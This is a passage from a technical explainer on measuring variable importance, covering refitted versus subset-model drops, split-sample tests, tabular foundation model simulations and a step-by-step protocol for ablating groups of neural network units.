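A default setting may explain this. At each split, the random-forest software considers a number of inputs equal to the square root of the total, rounded down. Removing one of four inputs lowers that number from two to one, so the refitted forest differs from the full one in this setting as well as in the missing input. The p-value therefore shows that the two forests perform differently but doesn't establish that x4 carries information.

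*Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (Zhao and Williamson, 2026) describes a solution that Williamson and colleagues published in 2023, which is to estimate the performance of the full and reduced readouts on separate halves of the data. Random differences between the halves keep the variance above zero, so the test remains valid when the group adds nothing.

Splitting the sample makes small drops harder to detect. Suppose the prediction errors are normally distributed with variance 1, so the squared errors have variance 2. With 1,000 test examples, 500 for each readout, the standard error of the drop is √(2/500 + 2/500) = 0.09. An estimated drop must reach about 0.15 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the target has variance 2, that is 7% of its variance.

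A nonsignificant result is weak evidence of redundancy. In this example, an estimate of zero is compatible with a true drop of up to 0.15. The researcher should decide in advance which drops are small enough to ignore, then check that the upper limit of the interval falls within that range.

### Estimates from models that are already fitted

Refitting a readout for each of several thousand units can take a lot of computation. In 2022, Gan and colleagues introduced a method that instead trains many models, each on a random subset of the examples and inputs. For each example, the method uses only the models that were not trained on it. It scores an input by comparing the average prediction of all these models with the average prediction of those trained without the input. Scoring another input requires no further training.

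Zhao and Williamson extended this method to groups and compared it with refitting. For squared error, the true values that the two methods estimate differ by the avoidable error of the models without the group minus that of the full set of models. The two methods therefore agree in large samples if both kinds of model approach the best possible predictor quickly enough.

The test used 1,000 examples with 60 inputs, only two of which affected a yes-or-no outcome. The true drop from removing either of those two was 0.071. The table shows the average estimates over 200 simulated datasets and how often the 95% intervals contained the true value.

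| Model | Subset models: estimate | Intervals containing 0.071 | Refitting: estimate | Intervals containing 0.071 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (correct form) | 0.069 | 92% | 0.072 | 88% |
| Linear regression | 0.059 | 58.5% | 0.062 | 90% |
| Random forest | 0.036 to 0.054 | 0 to 8% | 0.059 | 57.5% |

The intervals account for variation between samples but not for error from a model that fits the target poorly. With random forests, the subset method gave narrow intervals that almost always missed the true value. An interval around a refitted drop from a linear readout has the same limitation.

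In a second simulation, Zhao and Williamson sorted 800 inputs into 14 overlapping groups. All 120 predictive inputs belonged to at least two of groups 1, 2 and 3. In each of 500 simulated datasets, the subset method and refitting both gave intervals entirely above zero for these three groups. The scores were 0.080 with the subset method and 0.052 to 0.054 with refitting.

The methods handle overlap differently, which explains at least part of this gap. Refitting without group 1 kept the predictive inputs that only groups 2 and 3 share. The subset method excluded every model that used any input from group 1, which also excluded all models that used group 2 or 3. It therefore measured the loss of all the predictive inputs together and gave the three groups identical scores.

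The subset method also gave the 11 irrelevant groups slightly negative scores, between −0.005 and −0.002. Each model used five randomly chosen groups, and 77% of the models had at least one predictive group. Among models without a particular irrelevant group, that share was at least 80%. These models may therefore have performed better because they received predictive inputs more often.

Zhao and Williamson also applied both methods to data on 611 HIV viruses, using about 800 features of each virus's protein sequence to predict whether an antibody could neutralise it. Both methods ranked the same three groups of features among the most important, including the sites where the antibody binds. For individual features within the binding-site group, the refitting intervals often included zero. This is consistent with a signal spread over correlated features, in which case scores for groups are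 more informative than scores for individual features.

The subset method may not save computing time when there are few groups. For 14 groups, refitting requires one full model and 14 reduced ones, or a small multiple of that with cross-validation. The HIV analysis used 2,000 models, although each was fitted on only some of the features. The subset method is more attractive for a layer with thousands of units.

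Existing software covers most of these measurements. The R package by Burk and colleagues calculates ordinary and conditional permutation scores, refitted drops and alone scores, with intervals, for single inputs or groups of inputs. It works only with models from mlr3, a family of R packages. A researcher could export a network's activations as a table and fit readouts in mlr3, but would have to ablate the original network separately.

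### A simulation with tabular foundation models

*Tabular foundation models* reduce the work of refitting, because they predict the labels of new rows from the labelled rows in their input without changing any weights. A researcher can get a refitted drop by removing a column from the input and running the model again. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, against three kinds of boosted decision trees and elastic net, a penalised linear regression.

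Yasenov and Adams-Cohen generated data with 200 or 1,000 training examples, 10 or 50 inputs, three levels of correlation and four kinds of target, for 48 combinations. Some inputs had a redundant partner, and the target depended on the average of the two. Others had a correlated partner that did not affect the target, and 60% of the inputs were irrelevant. They calculated the true scores from formulas and repeated each combination 50 times.

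The table gives the average rank correlation between the estimated and true refitted drops, leaving out the irrelevant inputs.

| Model | Linear target | Nonlinear target without products | Target made only of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Boosted trees | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Elastic net | 0.93 | 0.21 | −0.08 |

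Elastic net was as good as any other model when the target was linear, but its ranking was almost useless when the target was made of products. The foundation models ranked the inputs better than the boosted trees on average. But with 1,000 examples, 50 inputs, a correlation of 0.9 and a target made of products, the boosted trees were better at identifying which inputs had a nonzero refitted drop.

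When the target was made only of products, every true alone score was zero, but the absolute values of the boosted trees' estimated scores added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the target's variance. For the foundation models, the totals were 0.07 and 0.32 times the variance. The boosted trees reused settings chosen for all the inputs, which may have caused severe overfitting when only one input was available. Part of the foundation models' advantage may therefore come from this choice of settings rather than from better models.

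Measuring the refitted drops alone required about 62,000 fits per model. To reduce computation, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen halved the number of TabPFN-3 predictions they averaged and calculated Shapley values only for datasets with 10 inputs. For datasets with 200 examples and 50 inputs, they also measured refitted drops for only 30 of the inputs.

### A protocol

*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks in a system that looks for predictive features in DNA and RNA sequences. The system tests whether the same features appear in random subsamples of the data, whether each feature is associated with the target by itself, and whether the model loses accuracy without it. But it first reduces each model to its ten most important features. If this step discards a feature's only substitute, the feature will look necessary in the accuracy test.

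For a neural network, the following order avoids that problem and the statistical faults above.

1. State the claim. Specify the target, the loss and the kind of readout, and whether the claim concerns one trained network or the information in its activations. Decide how small a refitted drop must be to count as negligible.

2. Fix the groups before measuring any drops. Testing 4,096 irrelevant units one at a time at the 5% level would produce about 205 false positives, so a search over many groups needs a correction for multiple tests. Burk and colleagues recommend controlling the expected share of false positives in exploratory work, and the chance of even one false positive in confirmatory work.

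3. Choose the replacement value for the frozen drop. The mean is a reasonable default for a linear readout. In a deeper network, compare it with an optimised constant, since a large difference would suggest that the mean itself causes part of the damage.

4. Measure all three scores on the same held-out examples, with the same loss. Refit the full readout as well as the reduced one, and choose the penalty separately for each. If the two readouts perform about equally, use a split sample to test whether the drop is zero.

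5. Measure the same scores for random groups with the same number of components and similar variance, as in the experiments with random subspaces. With 19 random groups, a group that is no different from them has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest.

6. Repeat the refits with different seeds and data splits. The software by Burk and colleagues warns users who try to calculate corrected intervals from fewer than ten resampled splits. The correction is necessary because the splits share training examples. For ten random splits that each use two-thirds of the data for training, it makes the standard error about 2.4 times as large.

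7. Remove suspected substitutes together. Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*, define the importance of one group after another is already gone, which is the score without the first group minus the score without either. In the four-unit example, b has an importance of zero while a is present and 50% once a is gone. In a network with self-repair, record the activations both before and after the ablation, because a backup may carry the signal only afterwards.

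8. Report an interval for each score. A claim that a group is irreplaceable depends on the lower limit of the refitted drop, which should exceed the negligible range. A claim of redundancy depends on the upper limit, which should fall within it, and on an alone score clearly above zero.
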